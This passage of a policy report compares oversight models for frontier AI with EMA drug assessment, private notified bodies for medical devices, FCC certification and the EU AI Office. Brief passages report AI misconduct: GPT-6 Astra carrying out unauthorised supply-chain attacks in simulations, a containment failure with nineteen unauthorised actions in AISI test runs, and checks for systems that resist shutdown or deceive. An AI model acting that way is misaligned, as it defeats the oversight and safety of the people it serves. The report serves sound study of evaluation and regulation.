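AISI's access to models may also depend on the US government. The British announcement of 12 October said that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". A day later, Conner listed as an unanswered question whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British law compelling access could leave an American company unable to obey both countries' rules.

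OpenAI made the decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards, despite its Critical rating. That may well have been the right decision, since a dangerous ability matters less if the safeguards reliably keep people from using it. But AISI could only supply evidence, whereas California's regulators could refuse to approve Volkswagen's next cars.

A tester without regulatory powers may get some cooperation that a regulator would not. OpenAI let AISI test its models with the cyber safeguards off, and AI companies have let the institute attack their internal monitoring systems. Companies might be more guarded with an agency that could use the results to fine them, although nobody has made this comparison.

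AISI's public record gives some reason to doubt that it is lenient with companies to keep their goodwill. On 28 September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Less than two months later, OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra to test before release. This is only one case, and outsiders can't see any findings the institute decided not to publish.

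## The European Medicines Agency's network of national agencies

A government that can't hire enough experts to test everything itself can share the work with other governments. European countries have done this for new medicines since 1995. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the procedure, but most of the scientists who assess the evidence work for national agencies, such as Sweden's Medical Products Agency. They produce a single opinion, and the European Commission then makes a decision that applies across the EU.

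### One medicine's route to approval

In January 2023 EMA accepted an application from the Japanese company Eisai to sell lecanemab, a drug that modestly slows early Alzheimer's disease. A company with a new drug for a neurodegenerative disease, cancer or one of several other conditions has to apply through EMA rather than a single country's agency. As in the United States, the company runs and pays for the clinical trials, so the procedure mainly consists of judging evidence the company has collected.

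EMA advises companies to meet its staff and the rapporteurs about seven months before submitting an application. A rapporteur is a member of EMA's main scientific committee who leads an assessment. The committee has members from every EU country, and it appoints a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur from different countries according to the expertise their agencies can offer.

A drug company using EMA's procedure doesn't choose which national agencies assess its drug. A carmaker, by contrast, could take its next model to another country's approval authority if it disliked the first one. Many generic drugs can go through a different procedure, in which the applicant picks the country that leads the assessment.

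The rapporteur and co-rapporteur each work with a team, drawn mostly from the staff of their own national agency. The two teams read the same file and write separate reports by day 80. Both use the same form, EMA's *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* (2021), which is 109 pages long before it is filled in. If the rapporteurs want a factory or trial site inspected and the committee agrees, inspectors from the national agencies do the inspection. Meanwhile, EMA's drug-safety committee reviews the company's plan for managing the drug's risks after it goes on sale.

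According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, other members of the main committee then act as peer reviewers, checking how the two teams did their work and whether their reasoning is sound. Everyone then meets to merge the two reports into one. By day 120 the committee adopts a list of questions for the company, and the clock stops, usually for three months, while the company prepares its answers.

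The rapporteurs assess the answers, and by day 180 the committee usually has a second list of questions. The clock then stops for about another month while the company responds. If the committee still has major objections, it can ask the company to address them in person. It can also consult outside doctors and patients. By day 210 it must adopt an opinion. Most opinions are unanimous, but when the committee decides by majority, EMA publishes the dissenting opinions and the names of the members who hold them.

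The Commission then makes the legally binding decision, usually within 67 days, according to Pink Sheet's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*. An approval is valid in every EU country and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as EUPATI's *Assessment, opinion and EC decision* explains. A refusal keeps the medicine off the whole EU market.

In July 2024 the committee recommended refusing lecanemab because its small benefit did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Eisai appealed. On appeal, a different rapporteur and co-rapporteur take over, and they may consider only the points the company raises and the data that were available for the first opinion. In November 2024 the committee recommended approval for a smaller group of patients, excluding people with two copies of a gene variant that makes bleeding more likely. The Commission then asked the committee to look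 at newer safety information. The committee kept its opinion, and the Commission approved the drug in April 2025.

When the committee reversed its decision, it excluded the patients at greatest risk, which changed the balance between benefit and harm. A sceptic could read the reversal as a company getting its way by asking twice, but that reading overlooks the narrower patient group.

Having two teams gives some protection against a careless or biased assessor, because one team can notice what the other has missed. It gives much less protection against a company that leaves out a trial or falsifies its data, because both teams start from the same false information, as the FDA's reviewers did with the mouse data for Zolgensma.

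### The 210-day limit and the reform

The EU has just reformed its medicines law, but the 210-day limit still applies. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026 and that the new Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 enters into force on 23 December. Most of its provisions apply only from December 2028.

Commission officials told the industry in DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026) that the new limit will be 180 days. The details are in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the compromise text that negotiators settled in February.

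| | Current rules | Reform, from December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard assessment | 210 days | 180 days |
| Accelerated assessment, for medicines of major public-health interest | 150 days | 150 days |
| Time for the company to request a re-examination | 15 days | 12 days |
| Re-examination | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| EMA committees for human medicines | 6 | 2 |

These limits count only the assessors' time. EMA says an assessment usually takes about a year, including the pauses for the company's answers. The reform therefore gives the national agencies' scientists 30 fewer days but does not shorten the company's time to answer. EMA hopes that having fewer committees will free enough of those scientists to make up for the lost time, according to Labmate Online's *EMA welcomes agreement to revise pharmaceutical law in European Union*. The committee will also be able to stop an assessment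 within the first 90 days if the company's data are too poor to complete it.

Two other changes in the Council text would make assessors less dependent on the company's account. Many applicants will have to submit raw data electronically, which would let European assessors do more of the reanalysis that the FDA already does. The committee may also consider evidence that EMA has obtained from other sources.

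### Why national agencies trust each other's work

Assessors in different countries need to ask for the same things, or companies would get different answers depending on who led the assessment, so EMA's committees publish scientific guidelines. One covers trials of Alzheimer's drugs, including how to measure whether a patient is getting worse. A company can read it before designing a trial, and assessors in every country can hold the company to it.

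EMA also keeps a public register of experts nominated by the national agencies. Each expert declares any financial or professional interests, such as shares in a drug company or work on its trials, and EMA limits the expert's role accordingly. This is difficult in small fields. According to the Council text, few experts are available for subjects such as rare diseases, and many of them take part in research on medicines. The text therefore allows people with competing interests to comment before an assessment is final, but excludes them from the discussion and the decision. AI regulators would need a similar rule, since many people who can test frontier models well have worked for a company that builds them.

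Companies pay fees to EMA, which passes part of them to the national agencies whose staff did the assessment. A small country can use this income to recover some of the cost of keeping specialists it would seldom need for its own applications. Most of EMA's budget also comes from fees, which is an obvious possible source of regulatory capture.

EMA's permanent staff, around 900 people, check that applications are complete, keep reviews on schedule and prepare the committee's monthly meetings. They also remember earlier cases, including which questions the committee asked about a similar drug three years before, even if the rapporteur has since returned to other work at a national agency.

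The EU still needs scientists on the public payroll. EMA's own staff could not assess all its applications, and most of the people who write the assessments are public employees in permanent national agencies. Those agencies also approve medicines for their own countries, inspect factories and monitor side effects, so their staff keep practising between EMA cases. A government that copied EMA's small central office without the national agencies would lack the assessors it needs.

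### The medicines control laboratories

Assessing an application mostly involves reading. EMA has no laboratory, so when the medicine itself has to be tested, public laboratories in the individual countries, called Official Medicines Control Laboratories, do the work. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare, a department of the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, coordinates them.

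Each year, EMA draws up a list of approved medicines to check. Inspectors take samples from the market in several countries, and the directorate assigns the tests to laboratories with the right equipment. The laboratories check, for instance, whether a tablet contains the stated dose and no more impurities than the rules allow.

For vaccines and medicines made from blood, a country can require a public laboratory to test every batch before sale. One laboratory tests the batch and issues a certificate that the other EU countries must accept, which avoids a lot of duplicate testing. EMA pays for two opinions on whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, which competent people can disagree about, but one good laboratory is usually enough to measure a vaccine's strength.

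Under the reform, as under the old law, the main committee can also ask a control laboratory to test a medicine before approval, to check that the manufacturer's own quality tests work. An AI regulator could similarly run a developer's evaluation on a model with a known dangerous ability, to see whether the evaluation detects it.

A contamination case in 2018 showed the limits of shared testing. Regulators learned that valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, contained NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer. The contaminated valsartan came from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese supplier that had changed its manufacturing process in 2012. It had stayed on sale for years because the standard tests did not cover NDMA.

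As with Volkswagen, running the standard test in more laboratories would not have helped. The network was more useful once people knew what to look for. Public laboratories in countries including France, Germany and Switzerland developed different methods for detecting NDMA and shared them, so others could start testing without first inventing a method. A group of AI institutes could also gain from sharing a new test, but it would need some members to work on tests that nobody had asked for.

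### Uneven work and Britain's departure

Each country's agency can offer to lead assessments. Agencies in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands lead them regularly, while those of several smaller or newer member states seldom do. Population explains only part of this difference, since Sweden has about 10 million people. An agency builds up its staff of specialists in manufacturing, animal studies and clinical trials by winning assessments, which is hard to do without those specialists.

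Since 2013 EMA has allowed a rapporteur to assemble a team from several countries. An agency that can't assess a whole application can gain experience by assessing one part of it, such as the manufacturing chapter. This is probably the part of the system that would be most useful to small AI institutes.

Britain's agency, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had been one of the busiest. When Britain decided to leave the EU, EMA had to find new rapporteurs or co-rapporteurs for more than 370 medicines, several times an equal share among the 28 member states. These medicines were already on the market, but rapporteurs continue to review side effects and proposed changes after approval. EMA asked the remaining agencies about their expertise and spare capacity, divided the medicines accordingly, and finished in April 2018.

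EMA itself was in London and had to move. In August 2018 it said it expected to lose about 30% of its staff. To protect the assessment of medicines, it cut back other work, postponing many new guidelines and suspending the publication of companies' clinical data. So the network could replace one of its strongest members, but it gave up some transparency and some preparation for future medicines in the process.

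EMA also had nearly three years between the British vote to leave the EU in June 2016 and its own move in March 2019. The remaining agencies already knew the forms and guidelines, and they had staff who had assessed similar drugs. If Britain's AISI stopped working with other governments, no institute elsewhere could take over Zero Energy without a long handover, and some might not have the staff to run it.

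Leaving was also hard on Britain. The MHRA was a large, experienced agency that kept its scientists and had full legal powers, but it didn't try to assess every new drug from scratch. For several years it relied on the Commission's decisions for many new medicines in Great Britain. Since January 2024 it has used a broader procedure that draws on approvals by several foreign regulators, including EMA and the FDA.

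### The international network of AI institutes

AI institutes also have a network, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

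Its joint tests have mostly been experiments in how to test. In the first, British, American and Singaporean testers ran the same evaluations on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. The evaluations covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts that were not in a document it was given. The testers wanted to know whether institutes would get the same result from the same test, and found that small differences in set-up could change the scores.

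A later exercise, led by Singapore, tested the safeguards of two downloadable models in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. Participants translated harmful requests, sent them to the models and compared an AI grader's verdicts with those of human reviewers. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the automatic grading was not reliable enough to use without human checks. A single institute would struggle to do this work well, since few have staff who can judge whether an answer in Telugu is dangerous.

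In 2025 the network moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Members tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and how well they performed cyber tasks. The number of attempts and the computing budget again affected the results, and testers had to read the agents' records as well as their scores.

These results are useful and resemble the early work of writing EMA's guidelines, but they fall far short of EMA's procedure. The network has no common decision to prepare, and no member has to accept another's findings. It cannot assign a model to two institutes and require the developer to answer their questions. It also has no fee income to pay a small institute for part of the work.

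Some of EMA's method would still work without a treaty. Two institutes could assess the same model separately, exchange reports and publish their disagreements. AISI and CAISI's joint report on Kimi K3 was a step in this direction. More ambitiously, one institute could specialise in cyber tests and another in biology, and each could accept the other's results, as EU countries accept each other's vaccine certificates.

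Accepting another country's test results would be harder for AI than for vaccines. A laboratory can publish its method for measuring a vaccine's strength, but a cyber range loses much of its value if developers can train on it. Some biology tests contain information that governments would not want to send abroad. The institutes would also have to agree in advance on how much computing power to give the model and whether to leave its safeguards on, or the country receiving the result would not know which test conditions it reflected.

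### What smaller states can test alone

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models and little chance of being able to demand a model before its release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of nineteen such countries and the EU. It covers laws, guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, but excludes defence and national security. It records each provision separately, including who must do what and whether the provision is binding.

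The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law. Ninety of the 136 allow or require self-assessment, and 30 allow or require an independent third party. Some provisions fall in both groups because they let the organisation choose. Two of the binding provisions apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's 2025 Framework Act. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU provision, but its detailed findings include both.

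Schwab and colleagues sort the main approaches into four groups.

| Approach | Examples | What can happen after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty on the developer | EU | The AI Office can investigate and fine |
| Government does the testing | Britain, Canada, Japan | The tester can report it but cannot order a change |
| Government publishes test methods | Singapore, India | Nothing, since use of the methods is voluntary |
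| An existing authority adds AI to its rules | Australia, United Arab Emirates | Depends on that authority's power over its suppliers or licence-holders |

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds, so most are in the same position as AISI. But a government can sometimes get developers to meet its requirements by being a customer. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before a system goes into use and again after a major model update. In Australia, New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether a system resists being shut down or shows signs of deception. A developer that doesn't want the contract can ignore these rules, but the tests are feasible for a small state because they concern systems it is about to use.

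The more difficult tests are rare. Testing for "human uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what someone could already do, appears twice in the sample, in the EU's code of practice and in AISI's approach to evaluations. Most provisions that call for a test don't say what counts as passing it. EMA's guidelines largely define this for medicines, and without something similar for AI, two countries could run the same test and draw opposite conclusions.

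The paper concludes that, outside the EU, the gap is in authority rather than capability. But its data can't rule out a gap in capability, because the researchers recorded each body's legal powers but not its staff, budget or technical ability, as they acknowledge elsewhere. An institute with five engineers would look the same in the data as one with a hundred if both had the same legal powers.

Capability probably does matter. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI's containment failure in the summer of 2026 involved nineteen unauthorised actions across ten evaluation runs, and a small institute would have fewer people to guard against such a failure. A small state would do better to start with downloadable models, its own languages and the systems its government buys. It could then contribute those results to the network and use other members' work on cyber-attacks and biological weapons,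 if they are willing to share it.

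## Medical-device certification by private notified bodies

In the EU, public scientists assess new cancer drugs, but a private firm checks a new pacemaker or artificial hip. The manufacturer chooses and pays this firm, called a notified body. A certificate from any notified body allows the device to be sold throughout the EU. This system means governments don't have to hire engineers for every kind of device. However, it failed to stop a French company from filling breast implants with unapproved silicone for more than seven years, while the company's notified body kept renewing the certificates.

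### How a breast implant got its certificate

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country considers competent to check a certain kind of product and has notified to the European Commission. Most are private, though a few are public. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, trace the system to the 1980s, when the EU wanted to make it easier to sell goods across borders. EU law sets general requirements for a product, and European standards organisations write the technical details. A manufacturer that follows the standard can presume that its product meets the law. It can then put a "CE" mark on low-risk goods without outside approval, but a high-risk product needs a notified body's approval first.

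Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French implant maker, hired the German certification firm TÜV Rheinland in 1997. TÜV audited PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. After approving the system, TÜV audited PIP regularly to check that it was still following those procedures.

After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also needed a certificate for the design. It submitted the design file on 25 February 2004 and received the certificate on 15 March, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. That took 19 days, compared with the 210 that EMA's scientists can spend on a drug, although TÜV already knew the company. In the file, PIP listed the filling as a medical-grade gel from the American manufacturer NuSil.

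The country that designates a notified body also has to supervise it. TÜV was German, so German authorities supervised the French factory's certifier. France's health agency could still inspect the factory and take its products off the market.

### The industrial silicone

The criminal investigation found that PIP began using a different gel in October 2002. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen date the start to around 2000 and describe the substitute as a much cheaper industrial silicone. PIP used it at random, so some implants still contained the approved gel. A laboratory that tested only one or two implants might therefore have found nothing wrong.

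TÜV didn't test any of PIP's implants. It also announced its visits, and PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel before the auditors arrived. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight TÜV assessments between 1998 and 2008. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counts 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

The evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. The company deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the database but, according to the French courts, left the entries for NuSil gel alone. Purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply in 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write instead that PIP falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal. The courts' version is worse for TÜV because it means auditors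 could have found the problem by comparing NuSil purchases with the number of implants made.

Doctors eventually noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often, as the Associated Press's *Faulty breast implant victims should get compensation* (2021) recounts. The French health agency received information about possible problems in 2009, inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. French health authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. Of the roughly 30,000 women in France who had them, more than 18,000 had them taken out. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

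Injury reports were a slow way to discover the fraud. TÜV told the court that reported ruptures were in line with other manufacturers' until 2007 and rose only at the end of 2009. Even if they had risen sooner, TÜV might not have known, because the rules did not require anyone to send it the reports. Nobody told TÜV that American regulators had refused to authorise PIP's implants in May 2000, either. A private evaluator of AI models would have the same problem if reports of real-world harm went only to the developer and the government.

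AI developers could also make a substitution like PIP's, by giving an evaluator one version of a model and releasing another. The evaluator could check for this by repeating some of its tests on the public version without telling the developer which account it was using.

### What the courts held TÜV responsible for

PIP had no money left, so many women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. A German court dismissed her case in 2013, partly because TÜV was not obliged to make surprise visits or examine implants. On appeal, another court held that certification existed to help the manufacturer sell its product and gave TÜV no duty of care towards patients.

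Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the law. The resulting *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that the purpose of certification is to protect patients. It also held that a notified body has no general duty to visit unannounced, examine devices or check business records. The body has to take all necessary steps only when there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. Whether patients can then claim damages depends on national law. Schmitt lost her case in Germany in June 2017.

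French courts took longer and disagreed with one another. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according in part to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). The Paris court found TÜV negligent. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that, in a separate case, judges accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had received the certified model.

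The Cour de cassation accepted in May 2023 that TÜV had failed in its duties. TÜV's own auditors had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had inspected PIP's purchasing department. A year with 20,000 implants and no gel was an obvious anomaly, and under the EU ruling such a warning sign required TÜV to do more. An unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP hid the gel only when it expected auditors. Calling NuSil to ask how much it had delivered would also have exposed it.

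TÜV had argued that this comparison was harder than it sounds because an auditor would have to pick out one gel among many raw materials, work out which implants used it and allow for stock left over from earlier years. These difficulties reasonably explain why routine audits don't reconcile every material, but they are a much weaker excuse for missing a year with no purchases of the gel.

The Cour de cassation did overturn the damages, because the Aix court had made TÜV pay for implants certified from April 2001, before the date the Aix court itself gave for the start of the fraud. The case went to Lyon for another hearing. The same day, in *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation rejected the Paris court's view that TÜV had no duty to make surprise visits until September 2006. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more French rulings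 from 2024 that hold the certifier liable on similar grounds.

TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that criminal courts had found it to be a victim of the fraud. TÜV could have been both a victim and negligent. The rulings do not show that it was lenient with PIP to keep it as a customer, so the case is better evidence of weak checking than of capture. Liability gives certifiers a reason to check more carefully, but here damages were still in dispute 13 years after the fraud was exposed.

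### Journalists with fake implants

In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested whether a manufacturer could shop around for a lenient notified body. Their reporters posed as a company with a new all-metal hip implant, designed to resemble one that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010, and approached notified bodies and their agents in several countries. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul where an organisation offered to certify the implant for use in patients across Europe.

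Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that two notified bodies in Turkey, which also uses the CE mark, said they would loosen requirements to speed up approval. Of the firms named in the investigation, ITC said it had complied with the law and EVPU declined to comment. SGS said its technical review would have caught the problems with the hip implant, which would not have received a CE mark.

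SGS may be right. People trying to win a customer can promise more than their technical colleagues will deliver, and the reporters did not obtain a certificate for the hip. But a manufacturer that can choose among dozens of notified bodies needs only one lenient one, so even a small number of them matters. European carmakers could similarly choose where to seek approval.

In 2015, the Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten tried something similar, presenting the plastic netting used to bag oranges as surgical mesh and supplying a fake literature review. A notified body in Austria saw "no problem" with approving it, according to The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?* These stings show that some certifiers were careless or too eager for work, but not how common this was, because the reporters had gone looking for weak certifiers. Experiments that change who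 pays the auditor better measure the effect of payment.

### Safety alerts and recalls in Europe and the United States

In the United States, by contrast, the FDA reviews high-risk devices itself. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, identified 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010, then searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

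| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| With a safety alert or recall | 62 (27%) | 11 (14%) |

After the researchers adjusted for factors such as device type and company size, devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. For recalls alone, the rate was 4.6 times as high, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

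The two systems applied different legal standards, so it would be wrong to attribute this to private certification. In Europe, a device had to perform as intended and be likely to be safe, and it often needed no clinical trial. The FDA required trial evidence that a high-risk device was reasonably safe and effective. Even an honest and competent notified body would therefore have approved some devices that the FDA would not.

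The groups also contain different kinds of product. Of the 232 devices in the European group, 103 had no US approval, and some of these may never have been good enough to get it. Companies may launch riskier or less mature products in Europe because approval there is easier. The statistical adjustments can't fully remove these differences.

Recalls are an awkward measure of how well devices are reviewed. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of 28,556 American devices, found that those that had gone through the FDA's strictest review had 2.7 times the recall rate of those that had gone through an easier one. The FDA reserves its strictest review for the riskiest devices, which go wrong more often, so the higher recall rate doesn't show that strict review makes devices dangerous.

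Europe's faster approval gave some patients earlier access. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, among devices both systems approved, Europe's median lead was 36.3 months for those needing a full new FDA approval and one month for those using the easier FDA route. Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors made little use of many devices until American trial results came out. If so, patients gained less from early approval than the three-year lead suggests.

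The evidence about clinical data is clearer than the evidence about recalls. CORE-MD (2024), a research consortium, reviewed 71 high-risk heart devices and found that none had a published randomised trial before it received its CE mark. It found no clinical trial at all for 30% of the devices. The notified bodies may have seen unpublished data, but outsiders could not check whether those data justified the certificates. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of studies, describes an attempt to ask the manufacturers of 192 devices named in British safety alerts for information, including who had approved each device and on what clinical evidence. Only four manufacturers provided it.

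### The 2017 regulation and its proposed revision

The implant scandal pushed the EU to tighten the system. In a 2013 recommendation, the Commission set benchmarks for unannounced audits and acknowledged that notified bodies interpreted the rules differently. Binding changes came in *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which has applied since May 2021.

| | When TÜV certified PIP | Under the 2017 regulation |
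|---|---|---|
| Vetting a notified body | The national authority alone | The national authority with a joint team of experts from the Commission and other EU countries |
| Unannounced audits | Allowed, but required only after warning signs | At least once every five years |
| Comparing materials bought with devices made | Required only after warning signs | Part of routine checks on the highest-risk devices, where appropriate |
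| Reviewing clinical evidence | The notified body | For certain high-risk devices, independent experts can also review the notified body's assessment |

The comparison of materials responds directly to the PIP case, and a competent auditor following the new rule would have caught the missing gel. Surprise visits every five years protect less, since a company could cheat for almost five years before the first one. The European Union's regulation also requires notified bodies to test samples of devices against the technical file, which TÜV did not do.

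Joint assessment matters because a country might otherwise supervise its own certification firms too leniently, since they bring in business from abroad. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, the national authority remains responsible for monitoring these firms, including their subcontractors and subsidiaries. That monitoring would have covered TÜV's French subsidiary, whose staff took part in the audits at PIP.

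The expert panels, which the European Medicines Agency now supports administratively, bring public oversight into individual decisions. For a new implant in the highest risk class, the notified body sends its assessment of the clinical evidence to the panel, which decides whether to issue an opinion. The notified body can depart from that opinion but must justify doing so. An AI regulator could use a similar panel to review private evaluators' most difficult judgements without repeating all their tests.

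Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, which still usually either certify a device without conditions or refuse it. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (2025) found that notified bodies rarely attached restrictions to certificates for high-risk devices. Conditions, such as approving a device for two years while the company completes another study, would be useful when the evidence is promising but limited.

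The stricter rules also produced long queues for certificates, and on 16 December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) to simplify the rules. Certificates now last for at most five years. Under the proposal, notified bodies could limit how long a certificate lasts only in "exceptional cases". According to a response on the website of the European Society of Cardiology, problems with heart valves, pacemakers and stents may appear only after several years of use, and routine audits look mostly at quality systems. This is a serious objection, because the expiry date at least forces someone to look at the evidence again. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

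### Radio equipment in the United States

Private certification is easier for phones, Wi-Fi routers and other radio equipment in the United States than for medical devices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets limits on how strongly a device can transmit and on which frequencies. An accredited laboratory measures the device, and a private certifier reviews the results and issues the approval. The FCC stopped accepting applications itself in 2015, and private firms now certify tens of thousands of products a year.

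The FCC has several ways to check certifiers. For some new technologies, the certifier must consult FCC engineers before approving a product. Certifiers must also retest a sample of the products they have approved, generally 5%, and the FCC can demand samples to test at its own laboratory in Maryland. If a device fails, the FCC can withdraw the approval.

Two competent laboratories should get nearly the same answer when they measure a router's transmitting power, so repeating the test can reveal a careless or dishonest certifier. The repeat test is also cheap, and a mistake usually causes interference rather than death. Judging a heart valve is more like judging a drug, because reviewers can reasonably disagree about limited clinical evidence. Evaluating a frontier model is more like judging a heart valve, because the results depend on how the tester sets up the evaluation, and missing a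 dangerous ability could cause severe damage.

Even for radio equipment, the US government cares who owns the testing laboratories. In May 2025 the FCC voted to bar certifiers and laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries, after estimating that laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of electronics bound for the US. Officials were less worried about technical accuracy than about letting companies they considered a security risk help decide which equipment could enter American networks.

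### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the notified-body system for some of the AI it classifies as high-risk, mainly AI in products that already need an outside check under other EU laws, such as software that helps doctors read scans. The notified body that assesses the product also checks that it meets the Act's requirements, as part of the same procedure.

The other group is biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions. Developers can assess these systems themselves if they have fully applied the relevant European standards. If they haven't, or if those standards don't exist, a notified body must do the assessment. When the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

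Most of the other uses the Act lists as high-risk need no outside certificate. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan assesses its own product against the law. The EU therefore delegated much less to private certifiers than the phrase "high-risk" suggests, but it mostly relied on developers to assess their own systems rather than having public authorities test them.

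The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these requirements to biometric and other listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Its separate proposal on medical devices would move those devices to a part of the Act's product list where the detailed high-risk requirements do not apply directly.

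General-purpose models fall outside this certification system. A notified body checks a product with a stated purpose against requirements for that purpose, but a single frontier model can write advertisements, debug software or plan a cyber-attack. The Commission's original 2021 draft of the Act had no separate rules for such models. Legislators added them during the negotiations and put the AI Office in charge of supervising developers, without requiring a certificate before release. A notified body could therefore certify a diagnostic tool built on GPT-6 Astra for use in hospitals without anyone having certified Astra itself.

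## Outside AI evaluators in the European Union and Illinois

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to order OpenAI to provide access to GPT-6 Astra for testing, though the company doesn't need a certificate to sell the model in Europe. The office has wide powers but few engineers, so outside evaluators will probably do much of the testing. Illinois will rely on outsiders even more. From 2028, the largest developers must hire an auditor every year, and they won't need official approval for their choice.

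### What the AI Office can order

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, and it can require access through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict sales of the model or have the developer withdraw it.

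The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A developer can be fined just for refusing an information request, and the rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

These powers make the AI Office more like the EPA than like AISI. But delays at the EPA keep a carmaker's new cars off the market. A developer can release a model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to evaluate it, so the public uses the model during any delay.

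### A unit of 36 people

The unit responsible for these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The whole AI Office is several times larger, but many of its staff work on policy, research funding and other parts of the Act. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and does no enforcement work.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Stein and colleagues assumed up to a dozen people per threat. At that rate, the four risks could occupy up to 48 people, not counting staff who read documents or draft fines.

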